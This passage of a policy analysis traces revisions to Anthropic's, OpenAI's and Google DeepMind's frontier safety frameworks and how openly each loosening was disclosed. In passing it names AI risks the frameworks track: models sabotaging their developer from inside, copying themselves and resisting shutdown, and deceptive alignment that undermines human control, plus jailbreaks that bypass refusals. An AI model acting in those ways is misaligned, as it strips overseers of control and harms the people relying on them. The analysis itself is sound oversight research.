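A critic posted a harsher version of the story on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The critic wrote that Anthropic had "quietly walked back on the commitment" and that its web entry mentioned the new commitment but not the removal of the old one. They concluded that nobody should work on making Anthropic's models more capable. Someone from Anthropic replied that the claim was false, since the policy clearly specified the ASL-4 thresholds and Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against them before releasing it. The critic apologised and withdrew the LessWrong post. They later apologised on the Effective Altruism Forum too, explaining that they had trusted the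 reporting and remembered the original promise as being about thresholds.

The critic conceded too much, because Anthropic had promised evaluations in 2023, as the journalist who wrote the Obsolete article pointed out in the discussion. In its answer, Anthropic also did not address the accurate complaint about the web page.

The two sides were partly talking about different things because version 1.0 worded the commitment inconsistently. In one place, Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", while in others it promised to define only the capabilities and evaluations. An ASL was primarily a set of safety measures, so anyone who took the broad wording literally could also expect a description of the ASL-4 safeguards, and one forum reader did ask where Anthropic had defined them.

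By the day of the release, Anthropic had published high-level thresholds for ASL-4 but no definition of the ASL-4 safeguards. It described the evaluations in the model's system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety that came out with the finished model. So outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had settled on the tests before training, as version 1.0 required.

After the newsletter Obsolete published its article, Anthropic told it too that the policy contained the thresholds. Obsolete added this response, along with a note that the removal of the promise appeared in a redline linked from the web page. Anthropic's web page offers a redline for version 2.2 but none for version 2.1, so the file was almost certainly the one for version 2.2. That redline marks only what changed after March, so it would have contained the disclosure only because it reproduced the old changelog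 entry. A reader's comment under the article cited a better source, the last pages of version 2.1 itself.

| Date | Where a reader might have looked | What the reader could learn about the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Changelog of version 2.0 | Nothing, although the text had changed |
| 31 March 2025 | Changelog of version 2.1 | That Anthropic had dropped it, and why |
| 31 March 2025 | Web entry for version 2.1 | Only that there was a new commitment |
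| 14 May 2025 | Redline of version 2.2 | That Anthropic had dropped it, in an old changelog entry |
| 22 May 2025 | System card for Claude Opus 4 | Which evaluations Anthropic had run for ASL-4 |

Anthropic had disclosed the removal before anyone complained about it, so the accusation of secrecy goes too far. But "quietly" is fair, because Anthropic left the removal out of the summary most people would read and, when a journalist asked the company, did not refer them to the right page.

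The spokesperson also objected to the idea that Anthropic could update a commitment "at any time", citing the rule that the board approves changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That rule determines who approves changes and doesn't affect how clearly the public is told about them. Obsolete suggested that Anthropic should more clearly flag any change significant enough to need the trust's approval. But the trust doesn't approve revisions, and Anthropic has to consult it on all of them, so this test would not separate important changes from trivial ones.

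### Version 2.2: which insiders count

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to protect against. It did so by changing one footnote about insiders, meaning employees and others with internal access.

Version 2.0 said the standard should protect a model's weights from "internal employees", among others. A footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled engineer working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 excludes "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders".

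The old exclusion covered only people who met both conditions, but the new one covers anyone who meets either. As an invented example, suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 300 of whom count as sophisticated, and a foreign state has recruited two people, one of them among the 300. If we ignore the difference between "sophisticated" and "highly sophisticated", the old wording excludes one person and the new wording excludes 301 (300 + 2 − 1).

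On its web page, Anthropic called this "a minor revision", quoted the old exclusion and stated the new one. In the changelog, it gave separate reasons for each of the two dangers that ASL-3 security addressed.

For weapons, Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past those safeguards, was a more likely cause than theft, so the few employees who might be able to steal the weights made little difference to the risk. For AI that can automate the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic was mainly worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

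Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, disputed both the reasons and the word "minor". He noted that the new definition of a sophisticated insider depended on access to "systems that process model weights", a phrase Anthropic did not explain. If the phrase included everyone who could work with the weights outside a tightly restricted interface, it might cover a large share of the technical staff.

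He also argued that the exclusion could weaken protection against outsiders. The standard still covered organised criminals, who commonly break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. A company that doesn't defend its weights against an employee may have trouble defending them against someone who has taken over that employee's account.

On weapons, Greenblatt was somewhat sympathetic to Anthropic's view that security mattered less, but pointed out that people might steal a valuable model for other reasons and spread it widely. He thought the argument about AI research was weaker, because a thief who was hostile or less careful than Anthropic could use the stolen model to speed up their own AI development. ASL-3 security also had to be good enough for every model up to the ASL-4 threshold, not just for one that had barely reached ASL-3.

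The timing also raised the worry that Anthropic had briefly breached the old standard. Under the policy, it needed ASL-3 security as soon as it could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold. It might therefore have been in breach if it reached that conclusion about Claude Opus 4 before 14 May and its security met only the new standard. Greenblatt did not claim to know that this had happened, and suggested several innocent explanations. For example, Anthropic might have used temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. Version 2.0 had allowed interim measures, such as storing the weights on an isolated network, if they gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic might also have decided only after revising the policy that the model needed ASL-3, though this would have left at most eight days before the release.

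None of the records are enough to determine whether Anthropic was in compliance the day before the change. The changelog and redline show what Anthropic changed and when, but a reader would also need to know when it made its decision about the model and what security it had at the time.

One LessWrong commenter was more cynical, having assumed that a company would revise its safety policy whenever the policy got in the way of a release, and took this as confirmation. But the commenter counted Anthropic's web page of revisions as some evidence against that view, since a company planning to rewrite its rules secretly would be unlikely to keep one. Greenblatt said Anthropic's employees did not regard the policy as public relations. He thanked the company for the page, thought other developers' safety policies were mostly worse, and did not think the immediate risk was especially large. The journalist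 who had reported the ASL-4 change thought this one was a more significant retreat.

Anthropic disclosed this revision well by the standards of its others, publishing the old wording, the new wording, a redline and its reasons. Even so, one reader who followed Greenblatt's link could not find the comparison and had to ask how he had got it. It was behind a link labelled "redline". At the time, Anthropic offered a redline only for the latest version, and Greenblatt had made his own for the earlier ones.

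Anthropic described the effect on risk as "minor," but readers could not check that estimate without knowing how many employees the new exclusion covered.

### Version 3.0: the promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. The only exception for competitors' actions was the emergency clause. Version 2.0 described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

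Version 3.0 ended this on 24 February 2026. Anthropic says in the current text that its earlier policy aimed for an acceptable level of risk from its own models "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It now considers that a mistake because of a collective action problem. If a careful company pauses while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

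An appendix on competitors in the current policy still contains promises to delay. They apply only to what Anthropic calls highly capable models (those that cross its threshold for automating AI research) and only in two situations.

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
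- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if even one close competitor has weak safeguards, if the evidence about competitors is unclear, or if a model crosses the threshold for novel biological weapons but not the one for AI research. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing when the promises don't apply, which is a statement of intent that leaves it free to continue. The old text required it to hold back in all these cases, so the change loosened the policy.

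Version 2.0 had already moved in this direction with its footnote about rivals, but to use it, Anthropic would have had to lower a safeguard by revising the policy, with the board's approval. Now the policy itself allows Anthropic to proceed. Anthropic also added a requirement that both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust explicitly approve the Risk Report behind a decision to proceed if a comparison with other companies' models plays a major role in that decision. This gives the trust a veto in that one situation, though it has never had one over the text of the policy.

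The rewrite also came as the old thresholds were becoming harder to apply. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two AI research thresholds, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. The old commitments were therefore closer to having practical consequences than they had been in 2023, though this doesn't show that Anthropic rewrote the policy to avoid a threshold.

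Anthropic openly disclosed the central change in an announcement that gave its reasoning and in the policy's introduction, which describes the new approach as a change from the old one. Its two regular records, the changelog and the web entry, are much less informative. Both link to the announcement, but the only changes the web entry describes are the new Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps. As with version 2.1, the entry doesn't mention what Anthropic removed.

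The lack of a proper changelog matters more for smaller promises. Besides the change to the notice clause, several promises in version 2.0 are weaker in version 3.4 or missing from it. No changelog entry mentions these changes, which most likely happened in the rewrite.

| Promise in version 2.0 | Closest equivalent in version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Withdraw a deployed model, or delete its weights, if no interim measure makes the risk acceptable | None |
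| Notify the US government if a model needs more than ASL-2 protections | None |
| Prepare for emergencies, such as stolen weights, and run exercises | None |
| Show the board and the trust each decision to deploy before going ahead | Share each Risk Report promptly after approving it, and brief the trust regularly |

Anthropic may well still do some of these things, or promise them in other documents such as its compliance framework, but a reader could not tell from the RSP and its changelog alone.

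### Version 3.4: an open narrowing and a less obvious one

On 8 July 2026, Anthropic narrowed its guarantee of access to unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It disclosed this loosening more clearly than any other, giving the old rule alongside the new one in both the changelog and the web page.

The change could affect whether a report gets an outside review. Anthropic must commission one if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. The policy relies partly on employees who have seen the full text to object if they think the public version leaves out too much. Because the minimum number of these employees is fixed, their share of the staff can shrink as the company grows. For example, 200 people are 10 per cent of a staff of 2,000 but 4 per cent of a staff of 5,000.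 Anthropic doesn't specify who chooses these employees.

In the same revision, Anthropic allowed a Risk Report to describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, saying it wanted to avoid rushed analysis of very recent changes. It used the full 30 days in its next report, published on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July. It also tightened one rule by requiring itself to disclose where it had redacted a report's public version.

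The revised threshold for AI research is harder to interpret. Under version 3.1, a model crossed the threshold if progress in AI capabilities reached double the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. Under version 3.4, progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has observed without such help, over at least three generations of models.

Because progress now has to beat both figures, the new test is never easier to meet than the old one and is sometimes harder. Suppose, with invented figures, that capabilities would improve by 8 points a year without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate in the past was 10. Version 3.1 would set the threshold at 16 points a year, and version 3.4 at 20. If AI tools raised progress to 17, Anthropic would cross the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic can also find the threshold crossed if its models could replace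 all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost.

This threshold also determines which models count as highly capable, so raising it can postpone both the compulsory outside reviews and the promises to delay. Anthropic said openly in the changelog that it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress were still dramatically faster than it would be without AI. It reasoned that whatever was slowing progress might continue to offset AI's contribution, which would prevent runaway acceleration. One could reply that if the slowdown ended, the acceleration would appear with little warning.

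A careful reader can infer from this that the threshold is now harder to reach, although Anthropic does not say so directly. Readers cannot infer it from the web entry, which mentions only a revision "to better track the threat model of concern".

### Results by change

For every revision, the old text is still available and readers had no real advance notice. Because these facts don't vary, the table covers only where Anthropic disclosed each change and how it presented it.

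| Change | In the changelog? | On the web page? | Presented as a weakening, with a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0: autonomy threshold becomes a checkpoint | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2.0: sixfold buffer dropped | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| 2.0: weaker promise about ASL-4 | No | No | No |
| 2.0: wider grounds for lowering safeguards because of rivals | No | No | Only a reason, in the footnote itself |
| 2.1: promise to define the next level's evaluations dropped | Yes | No | Yes, in the changelog |
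| 2.2: more insiders excluded | Yes | Yes | Reasons given, but called "minor" |
| 3.0: promise to pause becomes conditional on competitors | Only through a link | Only through a link | Yes, in the policy's introduction |
| 3.0: smaller promises removed or weakened | No | No | No |
| 3.4: fewer staff see unredacted reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3.4: reports may be up to 30 days out of date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
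| 3.4: AI research threshold harder to reach | Yes | Only as a revision | Reason given, but not the direction |

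## What OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's revisions loosened and how they were disclosed

OpenAI has revised its framework once, and Google DeepMind has revised its framework three times. Both companies tightened some rules and loosened others. OpenAI openly stopped tracking persuasion, but when it narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned models, it did not list the change. Google DeepMind explained the removal of one threshold in a footnote and listed no substantive changes until its third revision. Much of its first framework consisted of aims, so some of its later changes are hard to classify.

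### Whether OpenAI edited the beta

The beta applied for almost 16 months, from 18 December 2023 until OpenAI published version 2 on 15 April 2025. Nothing suggests that OpenAI edited it in between. OpenAI restated the beta's limits and linked to the beta file in February 2025, and METR (2025) linked to the same file a month later in its survey of companies' policies. OpenAI's file still has the original date on its cover, and its definitions of the risk levels match those in AGORA's copy.

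This evidence isn't conclusive, because a company can replace a file without changing its address or printed date, and the beta had no changelog to record small edits. But the central limits were the same in February 2025 as in December 2023, so comparing the beta with version 2 should catch the important changes.

### Persuasion and self-copying

OpenAI tracked cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy under the beta. Under version 2, it tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

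In the beta, a model rated high for persuasion if its output was as persuasive as "a country-wide change agent", and critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI could not release a model that scored high after safeguards, or continue developing one that scored critical. Version 2 loosened this by setting no limit on persuasion.

OpenAI disclosed its removal of persuasion well. Its announcement said it would handle persuasion "outside the Preparedness Framework", through rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The framework explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One could object that deaths and dollars are poor measures of the danger OpenAI described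 in the beta, where it called superhuman persuasion "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". But even readers who object can tell what changed. Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

OpenAI was less direct about autonomy, which it split into three abilities. It still tracks AI self-improvement, but it moved the other two to its list for further research. These are long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction, and autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown.

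Under the beta, a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction was at the critical level, and OpenAI could not develop it further unless safeguards brought the score down. Under version 2, OpenAI plans to respond to this ability by making it a tracked category, which would presumably take another revision. This change is also a loosening. OpenAI explained the change in a box in the framework, saying that the threat models were not yet mature enough for tracking. But in the changelog and the announcement, it listed both abilities under its new research categories without mentioning that it used to track them, so they look like additions.

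### The levels that remained

OpenAI said it dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no part in its work in practice. This alone changed little, since the company could already release models at either level. OpenAI made larger changes to the definitions of high and critical, which it did not describe in the changelog.

| Threshold | Beta | Version 2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
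| Weapons, high | An expert could develop a novel threat, or anyone with basic training could create a threat | Someone with a basic technical background could create a known threat | Looser for experts |
| Weapons, critical | Among other routes, anyone at all could create a known threat | This route is gone | Looser |
| Cybersecurity, critical | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in all software projects | It can do so in many well-defended critical systems | Stricter |
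| AI research, critical | The model can do AI research fully autonomously, such as finding a way to halve the computing power needed | It is a superhuman researcher, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Probably looser |

In the beta, OpenAI rated a model high if it helped an expert devise a novel weapon, even a weak one, because it treated such a weapon as an early sign of worse ones. Version 2 counts only "highly dangerous" novel threats, which it rates critical, so helping to devise a weaker one meets neither threshold.

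For AI research, OpenAI gave the example of a new generation of models arriving in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If a model cut those 20 weeks to eight, progress would be 2.5 times as fast. That would fall short of the fivefold speedup in the new test, even if the model had independently found the kind of efficiency gain that made a model critical in the beta.

OpenAI announced these edits under the heading "Clarified capability levels". One of the four edits is stricter, so OpenAI left out a tightening as well as loosenings. But a reader who trusted the word "clarified" would have had no reason to compare the old and new definitions.

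### Scores before and after safeguards

Under the beta, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower when the company repeated its tests with safeguards in place. Version 2 dropped that score, and OpenAI now tests what the model can do, describes the safeguards in a separate report and judges whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

OpenAI listed this change and called the old approach "flawed". In a hypothetical example of the flaw, a model without safeguards answers 80 of 100 questions about weapons. After training to refuse such requests, it answers five and scores as safe, but an attacker who gets past the refusals with a jailbreak can still get 80 answers. The second score reveals this only if the testers also try to break the safeguards.

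OpenAI's revision lets it release a model that would have scored "high" even after safeguards, if it finds the safeguards sufficient. However, OpenAI should also now hold back a model that refuses harmful requests but whose safeguards are easy to bypass, which might have passed under the old scoring. Compliance is also harder for outsiders to check, because instead of comparing a published score with the "medium" limit, they have to assess an argument that the safeguards are sufficient, parts of which OpenAI may redact.

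The rule also became weaker for AI research. Under the beta, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored high for autonomy after safeguards. The specific guidelines in version 2 require only security controls for a model at the high level of self-improvement, although OpenAI's general rule about minimising risk before release still applies.

In the announcement, OpenAI described Capabilities Reports as the new name for its Scorecard. It did not mention that the Scorecard was also supposed to contain the scores after safeguards.

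### The promise to test fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples, can make a model much better at one task. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model reaches the high threshold for biology if it scores 50 on a test. It scores 35 as released and 60 after someone fine-tunes it on virology. A company that tests only the released model would conclude that it is safe, although anyone who can fine-tune it could take it over the threshold.

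In the beta, OpenAI promised to run its evaluations on both base models and "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place. It wanted to measure the worst known case.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, claimed that the company narrowed this duty in version 2 without listing the change. The two texts support his claim. Under version 2, OpenAI tests a model at its most capable settings, in a form that almost never refuses, and with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). But these measures now depend on how much access attackers are likely to have. OpenAI gives the example of "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". For a model available only through OpenAI's own service, the company may now skip a test that the beta required.

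In its changelog entry on this part of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it was providing "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities and would "consider a range of techniques". Someone who read only that entry would expect testing to be at least as thorough as before. The announcement does not cover the subject.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for the narrower rule. An attacker who can only type questions to a model cannot fine-tune it, so the old test could measure an ability that no user could reach. If OpenAI later lets customers fine-tune a model, that change can require a new assessment under version 2. Some testing of modified models also probably continues, because the model version that almost never refuses may need special training.

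Theft is the weak point in this argument, because anyone who steals the weights can fine-tune them, whatever access OpenAI meant to give. Under the beta, a model's score without safeguards helped decide how strong the company's security had to be, and under version 2, a model that reaches the high level needs stronger security controls. Tests that leave out fine-tuning can understate what a thief would gain, so the model may get weaker security. Whichever argument is better, OpenAI should have listed the change, because it removed a duty.

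### Compute triggers and outside checks

The beta also required new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or OpenAI made a major algorithmic breakthrough, and it called for testing before, during and after training. Version 2 has no compute trigger. Under it, OpenAI tests frontier models before deploying them, and during development only if its forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous before release.

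OpenAI wrote in the introduction to version 2 that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities without as much training. If so, computing power is a worse guide to when a test is due. But OpenAI did not connect this to its removal of the testing trigger or list the removal in the changelog. It headed the related part of its announcement "Scalable evaluations to support more frequent testing".

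OpenAI tightened a rule in the same part of the framework without listing the change. The beta defined deployment as release "for external impact", while version 2 also covers powerful AI agents that only OpenAI's staff use.

OpenAI made outside testing of its models more conditional. The beta's introduction gave the Preparedness team the task of coordinating third-party auditing and attached no conditions. Under version 2, OpenAI works with outside evaluators if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible", so it could comply without ever inviting one. OpenAI did make outside checks of its security firmer, by promising regular audits for models at the high level. Neither change is in the changelog or the announcement.

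### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In version 2, OpenAI promised to review the framework and "potentially update" it at least once a year. Version 2 was 16 months old in August 2026, when OpenAI announced a rewrite after the incident. OpenAI may have reviewed the text on time and left it unchanged, but it had not promised to report reviews that led to no changes, so outsiders could not tell whether it had done one.

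OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the critical level. When it placed a model at that level in September 2026, it still linked to the April 2025 text. The earlier statement did not oblige OpenAI to update the framework, but anyone who relied on it would have expected a new version by then.

Under a firmer rule in Version 2, if a model reaches the critical level, OpenAI must halt its further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a critical standard. OpenAI did not promise to put that standard in the framework or to publish it. The company could therefore set the rules for its most dangerous models, and later relax them, without issuing a new version or adding an entry to the changelog.

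### Google DeepMind's four texts

Google DeepMind made its changes over three revisions, so a reader who compares only neighbouring versions can miss how far a clause has moved.

| | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy threshold | A model can acquire resources and run copies of itself | Removed | None | None |
| Recommended security for weapons and cyber thresholds | Not assigned | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
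| When the company tests | Aims for every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | "Regularly" | For a model's first external release, then after significant gains | As in 3.0, with new exceptions |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause, or add further protocols | The plan "may involve" a pause | No pause clause | No pause clause |
| What needs internal approval first, once a model reaches a threshold | Nothing specified | General release | All external release, and large-scale internal use of models that speed up AI research | All external release, and high-risk internal use of such models |

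Google DeepMind disclosed in a footnote to version 2.0 that it had removed the autonomy threshold. It explained that a new section on deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control, covered most of the danger. It thought level 2 security would be enough to deal with people misusing a model that reached the old threshold, without extra deployment safeguards.

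However, the new section covers a different ability, which is to understand one's situation and get around basic oversight. A model that could rent servers and copy itself, but not hide what it was doing, would have crossed the old threshold, but those abilities alone would not cross any of the new ones. The footnote also leaves a gap, because without the old threshold, nothing in the framework calls for level 2 security when a model becomes able to rent servers and copy itself. The change therefore loosens the framework, although Google DeepMind gave a clear reason for it.

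The company dropped another threshold without explaining why. Version 1.0 covered models that could help an expert (someone with at least a PhD) develop novel biological threats. Version 2.0 adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but covers only help given to a "low-resourced actor". That might include a lone expert but would exclude one in a well-funded group.

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind dropped a threshold for models that make attacks on poorly defended organisations much cheaper, and kept only the one for high-impact attacks. It also made the threshold for accelerating AI research harder to reach. In version 2.0, a model reached it if the model "can or has been used" to speed up progress substantially, and version 3.0 omits "can". Suppose the company finishes a model in May and shows in December that the model has sped up its research. The model could have reached the threshold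 in May under version 2.0, but reaches it in December under version 3.0. The recommendation of level 3 security that comes with the threshold may therefore arrive seven months later. However, Google DeepMind's warning tests should give earlier notice, and an effect that has already happened is easier to confirm than an ability.

### Recommended security levels

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set out its own security levels but did not yet match them to thresholds. Version 2.0 used levels from RAND, a research organisation that grades security from 1 to 5 by the kind of attacker it should stop. It recommended level 2 for the weapons and cyber thresholds, level 3 for models that speed up AI research and level 4 for models that automate it.

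The security level that Google DeepMind's revised framework recommends for weapons and cyberattacks is below the old framework's first level above ordinary practice, which corresponded roughly to RAND's level 3. The change looks like a tightening because the old framework didn't specify a level for those thresholds. For the same reason, nobody can show that Google DeepMind lowered its standard.

Google DeepMind also loosened its commitment in version 2.0 by writing that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It tightened the commitment again in version 3.0 by removing this sentence. It listed neither change.

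Version 3.0 widened another exception. Version 2.0 allowed lower security if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3.0 allows it if comparable public models have weaker security, whether or not they have done harm.

Version 3.1 raised the recommended security level for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation to 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google DeepMind listed this change and stated its purpose. The exception from version 3.0 still applies to the higher level.

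### When a company drops an aim

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind wrote that it was "aiming to evaluate" its models on a numerical schedule. In version 2.0, it wrote that it intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", and gave no numbers. Whether this loosened the commitment depends on how far stating an aim binds a company.

If Google DeepMind had tried to test a model every three months but managed only once a year, it would have kept to both versions of its framework. Testing once a year without trying to meet the three-month interval would have fallen short of version 1.0 but could have satisfied version 2.0, provided that once a year counts as regular. On this reading, the revision ended the company's duty to try to test every three months. Outsiders may learn when a company tested a model, but they can hardly find out how hard it tried to test sooner.

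One can also read the schedule as a description of plans that imposed no duty, in which case dropping it loosened nothing. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) gave early 2025 as the target for fully implementing the framework. Version 2.0 appeared on 4 February 2025, so the company may have replaced the schedule before it fully applied.

Some readers took the schedule as a plain commitment. *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* left out the word "aiming" and summarised the schedule as an instruction to run the tests at those intervals. The summary came from a critic with no reason to flatter the company, but for anyone who had relied on it, version 2.0 was clearly a loosening.

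Cautious wording therefore protects a company, because cautious commitments are hard to breach and any loosening of them is hard to prove. Anthropic had to report evaluations that were three days late because it had promised a fixed interval. A company that only aimed for that interval could miss it by months without having anything to report. For the same reason, a simple count of loosened commitments makes the company that promised least look the most consistent.

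A changelog should record even the removal of an aim. While the text included the numbers, outsiders could ask Google DeepMind whether it had met them and, if not, why. They have much less to ask about now that the text uses "regularly" instead.

Version 3.0 made testing firmer in one way by stating that the company "conducts" a risk assessment for a new model's first external release, rather than that it aims to. Later versions of a model were assessed if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Version 3.1 loosens this by assessing them only if Google DeepMind also believes the improvement could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. A footnote loosens testing further by letting the company skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, provided its reviewers would accept the risk even for a model that had reached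 a threshold.

### Conditions for release

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind said it would either pause or add protocols to make sure no model crossed a threshold unprotected. In version 2.0, it wrote that its response plan "may involve" a pause, and in version 3.0 it removed the sentence. The first change was smaller than it looks because version 1.0 already allowed an alternative to pausing, but the company had at least promised that protections would be in place.

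Together, the revisions weakened the promise to stop developing a dangerous model but tightened the rules for releasing one. Version 2.0 required an internal body to approve a safety case (a written argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough) before general release. Version 3.0 extended this to every external release, and to large-scale internal use of models that had reached the thresholds for AI research.

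Version 3.1 changed the internal use that needs approval from "large scale" to "high-risk", which tightened the rule in some cases and loosened it in others. A five-person team that uses a model to automate AI research now needs approval, while a harmless writing assistant for every Google employee may no longer need it.

Deleting the words "for example" made version 3.1 stricter. Under version 3.0, the company would find a model's risk acceptable "if, for example", it met certain conditions, so other grounds might also have been enough. Google DeepMind did not list this improvement either.

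### What Google DeepMind announced

*Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's post for version 2.0, listed three key updates: the security levels, the approval procedure for releases and the section on deceptive alignment. Its subtitle promised "stronger security protocols". The post did not mention the autonomy threshold, the testing schedule or the weaker wording on pauses. It described protecting model weights as a collective problem but did not say that the company's own adoption of the protocols might depend on other companies.

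The framework's record of changes was no more helpful. For version 2.0, Google DeepMind logged that it had fixed an incorrect link on 21 March 2025, about six weeks after publication, but it logged none of the substantive changes, including the removal of a threshold.

The company edited its post for version 3.0 after publishing it, so today's text is weak evidence of what it disclosed in September 2025. Press reports give some idea of what the original said. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) reported that the manipulation threshold came first in the list of updates. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, the company said it had expanded its approach to misalignment beyond exploratory measures.

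That was true of only part of the framework. Version 3.0 added protections for internal use of models that speed up AI research, which partly address misalignment. But the section on misalignment still had "Exploratory Approach" in its title. Google DeepMind also now called that section "illustrative only" and, where it had previously planned to monitor high-stakes deployments, said only that monitoring "may be applied".

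Version 3.1 reversed this. It turned the first misalignment threshold into a working one, with its own risk assessments, and dropped a second threshold for models whose reasoning nobody could monitor. The company listed the merger of this section with the one on AI research as a change, but not the removal of the second threshold. That threshold had been illustrative, with no safeguard attached, so its removal is another change that is hard to call a loosening.

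*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* noted that v3.1 was the only version of the framework without a press release. The company's list of changes has six entries, and the only one that could cover the new exceptions to testing is "more detail on our risk management process". The commentary praised the process as easier to understand and welcomed the apparent lack of a separate compliance framework at Google, but did not discuss the exceptions. If there is no separate framework and California's SB 53 therefore applies directly to v3.1, the company had 30 days to publish a justification for any material change. Its list gives a purpose for only one of the six entries.

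### Results by change

Readers can still find all the old texts, and neither company is known to have published a revision before its cover date. The table therefore covers only where each company disclosed a loosening and how it presented the change.

| Change | In the framework's own record? | In the announcement? | Presented as a weakening, with a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2: persuasion no longer tracked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
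| OpenAI 2: self-copying no longer tracked | Only as a research category | Only as a research category | Reason given in a box |
| OpenAI 2: some high and critical thresholds harder to reach | No | No | No |
| OpenAI 2: limit on scores after safeguards replaced by judgment | Yes | Only as new reports | Reason given, but as an improvement |
| OpenAI 2: less testing of fine-tuned models | Only as "more detail" | No | No |
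| OpenAI 2: compute trigger dropped | No | No | Only a general reason, in the introduction |
| OpenAI 2: outside evaluation more conditional | No | No | No |
| OpenAI 2: safety drills given less priority | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind 2.0: autonomy threshold removed | Only in a footnote | No | Yes, in the footnote |
| Google DeepMind 2.0: threshold for expert biological threats removed | No | No | No |
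| Google DeepMind 2.0: aim to test on a schedule becomes "regularly" | No | No | No |
| Google DeepMind 2.0: pause becomes optional | No | No | No |
| Google DeepMind 3.0: pause clause removed | No | Unclear, as the post has changed | Not in the framework |
| Google DeepMind 3.0: one cyber threshold removed | No | Unclear, as the post has changed | Not in the framework |
| Google DeepMind 3.0: AI research threshold requires actual acceleration | No | Unclear, as the post has changed | Not in the framework |
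| Google DeepMind 3.1: new exceptions to testing | Only as "more detail" | No press release | No |

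## Whether a promise its author can revise is a commitment

A company can escape a rule in its own framework by rewriting the rule or by stating in advance when it may lower its safeguards. All three companies have done both, and they wrote the advance exceptions mostly with competitors in mind.

### The emergency and competitor clauses

In version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic allowed for a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as reckless scaling by a rogue state, but only if AI itself was helpful in the defence. A rival's lead alone was therefore not enough to justify loosening. But the rogue state was only an example, so Anthropic might have recognised other emergencies, and it did not state who would decide that one existed.

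Anthropic set a lower bar in version 2.0 with its footnote about rivals. Anthropic itself would judge whether another developer's weaker safeguards posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation, but it did not promise to name the developer or publish its evidence.

In both versions, Anthropic's safeguards applied unless some event justified an exception. Version 3.0 reversed this for the promises to delay dangerous models, which apply only if Anthropic has good evidence that it is well ahead or that its competitors are being careful.

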